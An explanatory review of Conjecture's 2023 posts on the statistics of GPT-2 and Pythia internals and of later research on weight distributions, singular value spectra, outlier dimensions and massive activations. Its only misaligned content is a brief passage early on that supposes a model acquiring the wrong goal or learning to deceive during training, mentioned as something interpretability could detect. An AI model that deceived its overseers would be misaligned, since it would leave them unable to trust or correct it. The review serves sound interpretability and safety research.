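# Conjecture's "Basic Facts about Language Model Internals": what the 2023 series found and what later work made of it

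## What did Conjecture measure, and why?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Everything it has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect these numbers, but it is much harder to find out what they compute together. In early 2023, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published three posts on this problem using elementary statistics. The researchers plotted how the numbers inside a model spread around their average, how large they are at each depth, and how both change during training.

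The first post, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), appeared on 4 January and covered GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) followed on 21 February and covered Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. Readers' comments on that post prompted a short sequel, Conjecture's *Addendum basic facts about language models during training*. On its site, Conjecture lists only the company's name as the byline for the January and February posts. Later writers credit the January post to Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor. The February post thanks Winsor for his comments, which suggests that Millidge was its main author.

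### The case for a survey

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it focuses on circuits, small groups of components that together carry out one identifiable task. Conjecture argued for starting with a broad survey. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, it makes sense to look at a lot of data before committing to one part of it, and here the data were easy to get because the researchers already had the models on disk. Even so, few people had catalogued the basic distributions inside language models.

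Safety was a longer-term motive. If researchers understood how a model's representations form, they might notice during training that it was acquiring the wrong goal or learning to deceive, and perhaps edit the model to remove the fault. The three posts don't include any attempt to do this.

Conjecture also conceded that such statistics "cannot be meaningful 'explanations' for network behaviour in and of themselves", but they can rule out some explanations. For example, the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical theory of extremely wide networks, implies that training moves each weight only slightly from its random starting value. If a real model's weights have a clearly different distribution after training, the theory describes that model badly.

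### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. A stack of blocks then revises it. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each computes an output and adds it, so that in GPT-2 a block performs two updates on a token's vector x:

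x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Each block adds its update to the stream, so the update stays there unless a later block cancels it.

Attention's query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V) and the MLP's input matrix read from the residual stream, and the attention and MLP output matrices write to it. Queries and keys determine how strongly a token draws on each earlier token, and values determine what it receives. Conjecture's plots join Q, K and V into one matrix, labeled "attention QKV". They label the attention output matrix "attention dense" and the MLP input and output matrices "FC_in" and "FC_out".

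LayerNorm stands at the entrance to each part. For coordinate i of the vector it computes

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − m) / s + bᵢ

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and the gain gᵢ and bias bᵢ are learned. If every number in the stream doubles, the input to the attention part or the MLP stays the same. The stream can therefore grow from block to block without the blocks receiving larger inputs.

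The posts sort a model's numbers into weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the learned numbers, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, including the contents of the residual stream. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as that weight changes, and it determines which way training adjusts the weight. Anyone can compute weight statistics from the model file alone, but statistics of activations and gradients also depend on the choice of text.

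### How to read the plots

A histogram sorts values into bins and counts the values in each. The usual comparison is with the Gaussian, or bell curve, whose tails fall off as exp(−x²). The posts also use the logistic distribution, which looks similar near the centre but has tails that fall off only as exp(−x). The two are easy to confuse by eye, but their tails differ greatly. With equal variance, a Gaussian puts about 1 value in 16,000 more than four standard deviations from the mean, and a logistic about 1 in 700. One MLP input matrix of GPT-2 medium has some 4.2 million entries, so it would contain roughly 270 such extreme weights if they followed a Gaussian and 5,900 if they followed a logistic.

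A quantile-quantile plot makes the tails easier to see. It plots the sorted values against the values a reference distribution would produce at the same ranks. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points form a straight line. If the data have heavier tails than the reference, the points fall below the line on the left and rise above it on the right.

Neither plot shows where in a matrix each number sits, so shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would ruin the model but leave the matrix's histogram unchanged. The singular value spectrum does depend on arrangement. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches input vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Conjecture plotted these values against their rank, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a plot, a power law, in which the value falls as a fixed power of the rank, is a straight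 line. A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers gives a different curve, which follows from the Marchenko-Pastur law and is nearly flat over most ranks before falling steeply. A sharp drop at the end of the curve means that the matrix shrinks inputs along some directions almost to zero.

### The GPT-2 survey

The January post covers the four sizes of GPT-2 (small, medium, large and XL), from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, but only the comparison of weight norms at different depths shows all four. Most of the other plots come from GPT-2 medium: residual stream histograms after the attention parts of blocks 0 and 10, a weight histogram for the MLP input matrix of block 5, and singular value spectra for every block. For the gradient histogram, Conjecture ran the model on a single text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Averaging over many texts would by itself have made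 the result more Gaussian.

Conjecture made two further measurements to look for a link between the model and its data. It passed about 10,000 random sequences from the Pile, a large public text collection, through GPT-2 small and computed the spectrum of a matrix recording how the coordinates of the residual stream vary together. It then computed the spectrum of a matrix built from text alone, with roughly 50,000 by 50,000 entries recording how tokens vary together across 100,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the two spectra had a similar form, the model might have inherited its statistics from language.

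When a reader asked for the code, Conjecture replied that it was too entangled with the company's internal systems to release. It also admitted that the post shows only a few example plots and that it was asking people "to trust that the rest look similar". Outsiders could repeat the work, because GPT-2's weights are public and the measurements are simple, but they could not check the original. The January post also gives no measure of how well any curve fits. Its main claim, that weights and activations are nearly Gaussian, was based on how the histograms looked, and Conjecture corrected it in February after readers objected.

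Using GPT-2 also limited what Conjecture could test, because OpenAI had released only the finished models. One of Conjecture's explanations for the shape of the weight distribution was that the weights had started out Gaussian and hardly changed during training. Testing this requires a model's initial weights. A commenter pointed out that Pythia's saved checkpoints would provide these for the Pythia models.

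### The Pythia survey

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia so that people could study how models develop. It trained every size on the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes do not come from differences in the text. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. Conjecture used 142 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, from each of the five smallest models it could get. EleutherAI has since renamed the models by their total parameter counts, so the labels in Conjecture's plots no longer match the current names.

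| Name in the 2023 posts | Current name | Blocks | Numbers per token in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19M | 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 125M | 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 350M | 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 800M | 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |

Pythia's blocks also differ from GPT-2's. The attention part and the MLP work side by side on the same input:

x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x)) + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

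In Pythia, the MLP in block 0 therefore receives only the token's own embedding, without any context from attention. Conjecture suspected that this explains why block 0 often behaves unlike the other blocks in Pythia but not in GPT-2. So a difference between the January and February results may come from the architecture.

The February post repeats the histograms and spectra at successive checkpoints and adds quantile-quantile plots. It also tracks the largest absolute value in the residual stream on a random batch of text, the norms of weights, biases and LayerNorm parameters, and the distance of each matrix from its values at step 0. Conjecture plotted the correlations between the embeddings of the first 256 tokens, mostly single characters, and saw groups for digits and letters form very early and then persist. It also found the top 20 tokens for each of the top 30 singular vectors of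 some matrices and counted how many matched those at the end of training, but these matches appeared late. A weight histogram can therefore settle while the directions that researchers try to interpret are still changing, although Conjecture acknowledged that singular vectors may be a poor measure.

The checkpoints were too far apart to show how the spectra of the MLP weights changed shape during the 1,000 steps between the first and second. The early Pythia release also had inconsistent training settings across model sizes. One of Pythia's designers, commenting under the post, said these included batch size but expected no effect on the findings. The designer also asked about the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models, which Conjecture had left out because they took longer to process. Conjecture added that its own unreleased models behaved much like Pythia, but gave no details for assessing the claim.

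This time Conjecture promised a public repository with the code and all the plots, and the addendum refers readers to it. The addendum compares the singular values of the matrices in the 1B model's middle block with those of random matrices drawn from fitted Gaussian and logistic distributions. It also addresses a reader's question about whether a second training run would look the same. EleutherAI had trained each Pythia size twice, once on the full data and once with duplicate documents removed. Conjecture compared the pairs by "eyeballing" the graphs and found almost all the same qualitative patterns. It inferred that the results would probably survive a different random initialization, but a comparison of two datasets can't establish that. The direct test would be to repeat the training from different random seeds, and such runs now exist. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent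 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, lists ten seeds for each Pythia size up to 410M.

### Conjecture's other research, and the reception

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, and LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists scalable mechanistic interpretability among its first research directions. Millidge and Winsor had both worked with Black, Sharkey and colleagues on the "polytope lens", which describes a network by the regions of input space where it acts as a linear function. Millidge and Black had also studied the singular vectors of transformer weights, a method that the February post reuses. LessWrong's *Interpretability ML and AI* index lists two more Conjecture posts from December 2022, Winsor's study of the geometry of LayerNorm and an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express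 activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders later became the most widely studied method of their kind, while the statistical survey drew much less attention. Conjecture soon changed its focus. On 25 February 2023, four days after the second post, it announced a new primary safety proposal called cognitive emulation, which its *Latest Articles* page describes as an effort to build systems with predictable bounds.

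The Pythia designer responded most warmly, calling the February post exactly the kind of work Pythia was for and offering to collaborate on retraining models from altered starting weights. In November 2024, Matt Levinson's *Beyond Gaussian* followed up on the January post by fitting a range of distributions to the activations of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models. Levinson did not expect distributional analysis to become a primary tool in safety or interpretability, but hoped it would suggest directions for other work.

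Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (February 2025) links to Conjecture's January 2023 post as an example of work on how activations are distributed. The document is a guide to 21 areas of technical AI safety research, written for a call for proposals with a planned budget of $40 million. It links to hundreds of papers and posts, and includes this one under "White-box estimation of rare misbehavior", credited to "Beren and Windsor".

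The problem there is to estimate the probability of an output so rare that random sampling would never produce it. One approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the activations seen on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it falls in the region that leads to the bad output. The estimate depends heavily on the distribution's tails. A Gaussian gives a value more than six standard deviations above the mean a probability of about one in a billion, while a logistic distribution with the same variance gives it about one in 53,000. Open Philanthropy notes that Wu and Hilton, who posed the problem, have so far got better results from the main alternative, importance sampling. This method draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling.

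## Are the weights and activations Gaussian?

In January 2023, Conjecture described GPT-2's weights, activations and gradients as nearly Gaussian, apart from some extreme activations. In February it conceded that the tails were too heavy for a Gaussian. In later measurements on other models, the bulk of a typical weight matrix looks Gaussian, but there are more large entries than a Gaussian would produce. How many more depends on the matrix and the model.

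### The claim and the correction

For activations, Conjecture appealed to the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent contributions of similar size is approximately Gaussian. Each coordinate of the residual stream is such a sum, because every block adds to it and each addition combines the outputs of many neurons. Gradients are also sums of many terms. Conjecture's example, the gradient of the QKV matrix in block 10 of GPT-2 medium, had outliers at plus and minus 0.0001, which Conjecture attributed to a cap on gradient size. If that is right, the cap removed the tails that could have been used to test whether the gradient is Gaussian.

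Conjecture offered three separate explanations for the weights, since they are not sums over inputs. First, the weights might have started out Gaussian and changed little during training. Second, successive updates to a weight might be nearly uncorrelated, because training text arrives in random order, so their total would be Gaussian. Third, the updates might be only weakly correlated, both across a layer and across batches, and mix towards a Gaussian as the signals in an untrained network do. Under the second and third explanations, a model with non-Gaussian starting weights should still end up with Gaussian ones.

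Several readers questioned whether the distributions were Gaussian. One fitted curves to the published histograms and found that exponential decay matched them but a Gaussian didn't. This reader argued that if a language model were a collection of small independent heuristics, their sum ought to be Gaussian, so heavy tails are evidence against that view. Another reported from unpublished work that activation tails usually fall off more like exp(−x) than exp(−x²). A third suggested that the data might be a mixture of many Gaussians with similar means, which looks like a single Gaussian with fat tails.

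The table compares the tails of three distributions with the same variance, for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium. The third, Student's t, has a parameter ν that controls how heavy its tails are.

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Share beyond 3 standard deviations | Entries beyond 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.27% | 0.01 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 0.86% | 160 |
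| Student's t, ν = 5 | 9 | 1.17% | 2,400 |

In its February post, Conjecture agreed that the weights had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and placed GPT-2's activations between the Gaussian and the logistic. The sharper peak and heavier tails count against the first explanation for the weights, because weights that started out Gaussian and hardly changed in training would still be Gaussian.

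In the Pythia checkpoints, the timing of the change differed between matrices. The attention QKV weights shifted fairly suddenly to a roughly logistic shape at about step 20,000 of 143,000, in every size studied. The MLP weights took on that shape within the first few thousand steps and had settled by step 20,000. The attention output matrix stayed mostly Gaussian throughout. Residual stream activations also changed within the first few thousand steps, with outliers far larger than any in the weights. The gradients of the MLP output weights in the 160M model changed at about step 20,000.

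The logistic distribution is only an approximate fit. Quantile-quantile plots for the 160M model showed a mostly Gaussian bulk with tails heavier than a logistic's, and the QKV weights had the heaviest tails. Conjecture also tried a power law, which fitted badly, and a more general exponential family, whose fits were numerically unstable. A commenter recommended Student's t because its degrees-of-freedom parameter, ν, is a single measure of departure from a Gaussian that can be plotted against training time.

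### Later fits

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, fitted that distribution to the finished weights of about 30 networks, including language and vision models. They wanted a better way to store weights in four bits, which allows only 16 distinct values. The density of Student's t is proportional to

(1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

and approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. Dotzel and colleagues fitted both distributions to each layer and compared Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances, the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the fit. In their results, a ν above about 10 meant that the Gaussian fitted as well or better.

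GPT-2, the family behind the original claim, was one of the least Gaussian language models measured, with an average ν of 2.04 for its weights. Llama-2-7B averaged 6.78, BLOOM-7B 10.13 and BERT 13.13. OPT-125M, the only model broken down by matrix, doesn't follow the Pythia pattern. Its query and key matrices had a ν near 10, and its MLP output matrix had the heaviest tails, with a ν of 5.68. The rows for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B are identical, so a few of the published figures need checking. The general result still has practical support, because a four-bit format built around Student's t with ν = 5 usually preserved accuracy better than one built around a Gaussian, by 0.76% on average for Llama-2-7B.

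Two later papers reached the opposite conclusion. Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, reported that the weights of nine large models follow a Gaussian, with kurtosis close to 3. But they first discarded every entry more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the tails in dispute. A Gaussian trimmed this way has a kurtosis of 2.83, while LLaMA-7B's was 3.02. The trimming removed 0.49% of LLaMA-7B's weights, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian and 0.86% for a logistic distribution, so by their own figures LLaMA-7B's tails are between the two.

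The other paper, *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence. It reports Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances for each type of matrix in Llama-2-7B. The MLP, value and attention output matrices were all within 1 percentage point of a Gaussian in every layer. The query and key matrices had slightly heavier tails. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, fitted the key matrices better than a Gaussian in about half the layers. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and it resembles the Pythia result, where QKV had the heaviest tails and the attention output was close to Gaussian.

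This seems to contradict Dotzel and colleagues, who found that Student's t fitted Llama-2-7B better than a Gaussian by an average of 2.5 points. The queries and keys raise that average, which covers all the matrices, but they can't account for the whole difference. If the other five types of matrix lie within 1 point of a Gaussian, the queries and keys would have to lie more than 6 points away to produce an average of 2.5. Even a Laplace distribution is only about 6 points from a Gaussian of equal variance.

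A more likely reason is that the papers chose their "best-fit" Gaussians differently. Dotzel and colleagues illustrate theirs with a curve that has the same standard deviation as the weights. Large weights widen that curve, so it fits worse near the centre. A Student's t with ν = 7 lies up to 2.5 points from a Gaussian of equal variance, which matches the reported advantage, but less than 1 point from a Gaussian about 7% narrower. If Lifar and colleagues used the closest-fitting curve, both results can be true of the same weights. They also compared the Gaussian only with the Laplace, so they didn't rule out a moderately heavy-tailed t. This distance also isn't a good test of extreme values, because the 160 entries that a logistic puts beyond six standard deviations move the cumulative curve by only 0.004 points.

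Whether activations look Gaussian depends on where in the block they are measured. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, ran web text through Llama-3-8B and plotted four sets of activations per block. The inputs to the attention part and the MLP were roughly Gaussian, while the intermediate values inside them were closer to a Laplace distribution. Dotzel and colleagues also fitted distributions to activations, but they used random inputs, so their figures may not apply to a model processing text.

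### What the singular values add

GPT-2's singular values differ more clearly from what Gaussian weights would produce than the histograms do. If the 1,024 by 4,096 matrix had independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the Marchenko-Pastur law would put its singular values between about (64 − 32)σ = 32σ and (64 + 32)σ = 96σ, where 64 and 32 are the square roots of its dimensions. The largest would be only about three times the smallest. The singular values of GPT-2's weight matrices instead follow a power law over most of the ranks, then drop sharply.

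The heavy-tailed histogram can't explain the power-law spectrum, although Conjecture treated them in February as two signs of the same change. Independent logistic entries would give almost the same range of singular values as Gaussian ones, because the spectrum of a large matrix with independent entries depends on their variance and not on the exact shape of their distribution, unless the tails are extremely heavy. Shuffling the entries of a GPT-2 matrix would destroy the power law without changing the histogram, so the spectrum reflects relationships between entries. This also undermines Si and colleagues' argument from the Gaussian histograms that weights are independent and identically distributed, like noise, because the spectrum of such a matrix would follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

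Others had seen these power laws before Conjecture. A commenter on the January post pointed to WeightWatcher, a tool for analysing weight spectra, and to the published work behind it, which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney had developed over several years. They attributed heavy-tailed spectra to correlations that build up in the weights during training.

In Pythia, the three kinds of matrix differed in their spectra much as they did in their histograms. The MLP spectra followed a power law by step 1,000, the first checkpoint after initialization, and then changed little. The attention output spectra stayed close to the random-matrix curve. The QKV matrices in some blocks developed a few unusually large singular values, which kept growing late into training. The affected blocks differed between model sizes. Overall, Pythia's final spectra looked more Gaussian than GPT-2's.

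Conjecture first looked for an explanation in the training data. The covariance spectra of GPT-2 small's residual stream and of the tokens in text both followed power laws. A model that predicts text might do best by matching the text's statistics, and Conjecture saw support for this in a 2022 theory by Maloney and colleagues, which derives the scaling laws of language models from power laws in data. The evidence is thin, because power laws are common and Conjecture noted that the input data's power law differed from that of the weights. Token frequencies alone would produce something similar, since a few words are very common and most are rare.

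Conjecture's *Addendum* proposed that the architecture is responsible instead. Suppose each block only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds the result to the stream. Two blocks with matrices A and B then turn x into

(I + B)(I + A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Each term is a path through the network, and 16 blocks give 65,536 of them. If A and B have independent Gaussian entries, so does their sum, apart from a change of scale, but the entries of BA are not Gaussian. Liu and colleagues mention a related result, that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a Laplace-type distribution.

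Conjecture simulated such a network and judged by eye that the distribution of its output resembled the singular value histograms of the trained weights, most closely at depths of about 10 to 20. Pythia 1B, the model Conjecture used for comparison, has 16 blocks. But the simulation describes what a whole stack of random matrices does to its input, and Conjecture gave no mechanism that would make each trained matrix look like the product of the stack.

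The idea predicts that weights should be closer to Gaussian in later blocks, which have fewer blocks after them. In Pythia 1.4B this held approximately for the matrices that write to the residual stream. It failed for the half that read from it, whose distributions stayed about the same with depth or developed heavier tails towards the end. The near-Gaussian attention output weights are also a problem for the data explanation, since they were trained on the same text as the other weights. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on data with and without power-law statistics.

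### Starting from the final distribution

If trained weights reliably end up with a certain distribution, a model might learn faster by starting with it. Commenters on the February post proposed testing this. They reasoned that if the model trained badly or more slowly, something in the analysis or the training setup was wrong. If it trained at the same speed, the distributions were a side effect of learning. If it trained much faster, the distribution mattered, and developers could train models with less compute. One commenter added that a better starting point might remove the need for some of the techniques that stabilize transformer training, such as gradually increasing the learning rate at the beginning.

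Although no standard formula fitted the weights, researchers could start a new model from the same distribution by sampling from the observed histogram or shuffling the weights of a finished model. The commenter suggested training the shuffled model on different text, so that it couldn't benefit from a lucky match with the old data. Conjecture knew of no such experiment at the time and predicted, with low confidence, that the gain would be small. It expected the model to skip the early steps that set the scale and shape of the weights, but not to shorten the longer phase in which it forms useful representations.

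Both methods would test only the histogram of the weights. Shuffling removes the power-law spectrum, so a null result wouldn't show whether the arrangement of the weights helps. To test the spectrum, researchers could keep each trained matrix's singular values and randomize its singular vectors.

### Would Gaussian mixing hide the neurons?

Conjecture also worried that if each Gaussian activation is a blend of a great many signals, it may be hard to find neurons with a single identifiable meaning, and unclear how the network preserves specific information at all. The heavier tails weaken the premise, but the worry also confuses the residual stream, which is a sum, with the individual neurons that contribute to it. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. Each coordinate of the total can look Gaussian even if every neuron has a clear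 role.

Research from late 2026 suggests that many neurons have one main job. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offered this as a working hypothesis after studying image and language models. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), described neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

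Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a weaker property than having one meaning everywhere. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the Gospel writer. Facts were still spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these generally represented related concepts.

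*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Even if each neuron is readable, a full account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, because more neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many per token because it has far more neurons in total.

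## What are the outlier dimensions, and why do they form?

A few coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream hold values far larger in magnitude than the rest. Conjecture illustrated this in January 2023 with an animation of GPT-2 small, showing the first 64 of its 768 coordinates for the first 64 tokens of one text. Two coordinates stood out, one positive and one negative, and they were the same two for every token and in every block. Setting the model's outlier coordinates to zero has a large effect on its prediction error.

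Conjecture did not know why the outlier dimensions formed. They might be a numerical artefact, act as a bias, or help to normalise the other values. They might also be "empty" dimensions, which the attention layers and MLPs use for scratch work or unwanted values. A reader objected to this last idea, arguing that if the outliers were garbage, setting them to zero should hardly affect the model's predictions.

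In Pythia checkpoints across model sizes, Conjecture found that the largest absolute value in the residual stream grew rapidly at the start of training, peaked and then slowly declined. The gradients had no outliers of comparable size, so the activation outliers had to build up over many steps. The outliers also grew and then shrank across blocks. The first two blocks had none, and the outliers reached full size by block 2 or 3 and were much smaller in the last few blocks. Conjecture took this precise control as a sign that the outliers served a purpose.

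### One measure, two phenomena

An outlier dimension is large for most tokens, while a massive activation is an extreme value at one particular token, so a dimension's maximum value can't distinguish them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows both in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. At the first token, coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000. Coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

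When a model has both, the maximum mostly reflects the first token. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters in which the largest value averaged about 56,800 at the first token and 7,100 at the others. The January animation probably showed the other phenomenon, because *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates GPT-2's massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, all outside the 64 that Conjecture animated.

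Start-of-text and padding tokens may therefore have produced the inverted U in Pythia. These tokens receive no information from the rest of the text, so their vectors are almost the same every time. A late block can therefore learn to cancel their large values exactly, which is much harder to do with ordinary tokens.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add extreme values to the residual stream, the middle blocks leave them almost unchanged, and one or a few late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values come from an early MLP that squares a token's alignment with one direction and multiplies the result by a large constant. Almost any token acquires this alignment when it comes first, because it can attend only to itself and attention therefore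 applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position. Repeating Conjecture's plot without the first token would show whether the same explanation holds for Pythia.

### Why single coordinates?

Nothing obvious in a transformer's design makes one coordinate of the residual stream more important than another. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's function unchanged. A large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all *d* coordinates, adding only about 1/√*d* of its size to each. Something must therefore favour the coordinate axes for outliers to concentrate in a few dimensions.

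In February 2023 Conjecture guessed that outlier dimensions came from an interaction between LayerNorm and Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. If the coordinates are rotated, SGD still produces the same model, but Adam produces a different one.

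Three weeks later, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested possible causes on a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. To detect special coordinates, they first measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, so the heavy tails depended on the coordinate axes.

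They then removed everything in LayerNorm that depends on the choice of coordinates. Their version did not subtract the mean and used one gain for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss.

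Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with fixed random rotations at every point where a block reads from the residual stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both learned as well as the original, and both had a residual stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks use. With separate rotations, only slight tails appeared there. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the optimiser updates the weights, and they become large only when many blocks share those coordinates. This was only provisional evidence that Adam causes the outliers, because the researchers had not trained a model without it.

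In later experiments, a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with Adam reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100. With SGD, excess kurtosis stayed at about 0, although training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp, and 5 or less with SGD.

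Kaul and colleagues also designed OrthoAdam, which keeps most of Adam's speed. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which allows a head's attention weights to add up to less than 1. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to typically puts its weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The table gives the kurtosis for the 130-million-parameter model, averaged over its layers.

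| Attention | Optimiser | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam alone removes most of the outlier dimensions but leaves most of the first token's massive activations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the first token's kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1. This is the paper's best-known result, and it required both changes. At the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. The model predicted text as well as before.

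Kaul and colleagues concluded from such results that attention sinks and outlier dimensions are unrelated. The results from their small Llama-style model don't clearly support this, because OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference and only the combination removed the outliers.

Their experiments also give some support to the LayerNorm half of Conjecture's guess. With both changes in place, kurtosis was 3.0 when the normalisation step had a single gain, 188 with standard LayerNorm, and 381 with an RMSNorm that had a gain for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues had shown that Adam can produce outliers without separate gains. These results suggest that separate gains can also produce them, even without Adam's usual bias towards the coordinate axes.

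### How an outlier rescales the other values

Adam helps to explain where the large values appear, but not what they do. Qiu and colleagues argue that they control the size of all the other values through normalisation. RMSNorm, the simpler variant of LayerNorm in most recent models, computes

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where gᵢ is the learned gain for coordinate i. Take 768 coordinates that all equal 1, with every gain equal to 1. The denominator is 1, so nothing changes. If one coordinate rises to 100, the denominator becomes √((767 + 10,000) / 768), or about 3.74. The other 767 values shrink to 0.27, while the outlier comes out at 26.7. A gain of 0.004 on the outlier's coordinate would then reduce it to about 0.1. The outlier has cut the other values by almost three quarters while adding very little to the block's input.

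Qiu and colleagues found gains of this kind. In one of their models, the gain for coordinate 304, an outlier dimension, was as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1. This also answers the reader's objection to scratch space. Blocks may barely use an outlier directly, but setting it to zero before normalisation would still enlarge everything else, from 0.27 to 1 in the example.

GPT-2 may work in a similar way. In block 5 of GPT-2 medium, Conjecture found LayerNorm gains centred on about 0.45, with a tail of outliers close to zero. It suggested that these near-zero gains belonged to scratch or unused dimensions, but did not check whether those dimensions were also the activation outliers. Suppression isn't always strong. In a 51-million-parameter model trained for *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), the gain on the largest coordinate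 fell only to 0.69, compared with a median of about 1.25.

To test whether rescaling matters, Qiu and colleagues trained variants of a 2-billion-parameter model whose activations normally reached about 6,000. Capping them at 100 or less made training diverge. A cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. They then added a learned gate to the attention output, which reduces attention sinks and massive activations and leaves mainly outlier dimensions. With this gate, the model trained even under a cap of 10, and its final loss was only 0.003 higher than without the cap. Capping therefore destabilized training mostly by interfering with attention, and less by limiting the outlier dimensions.

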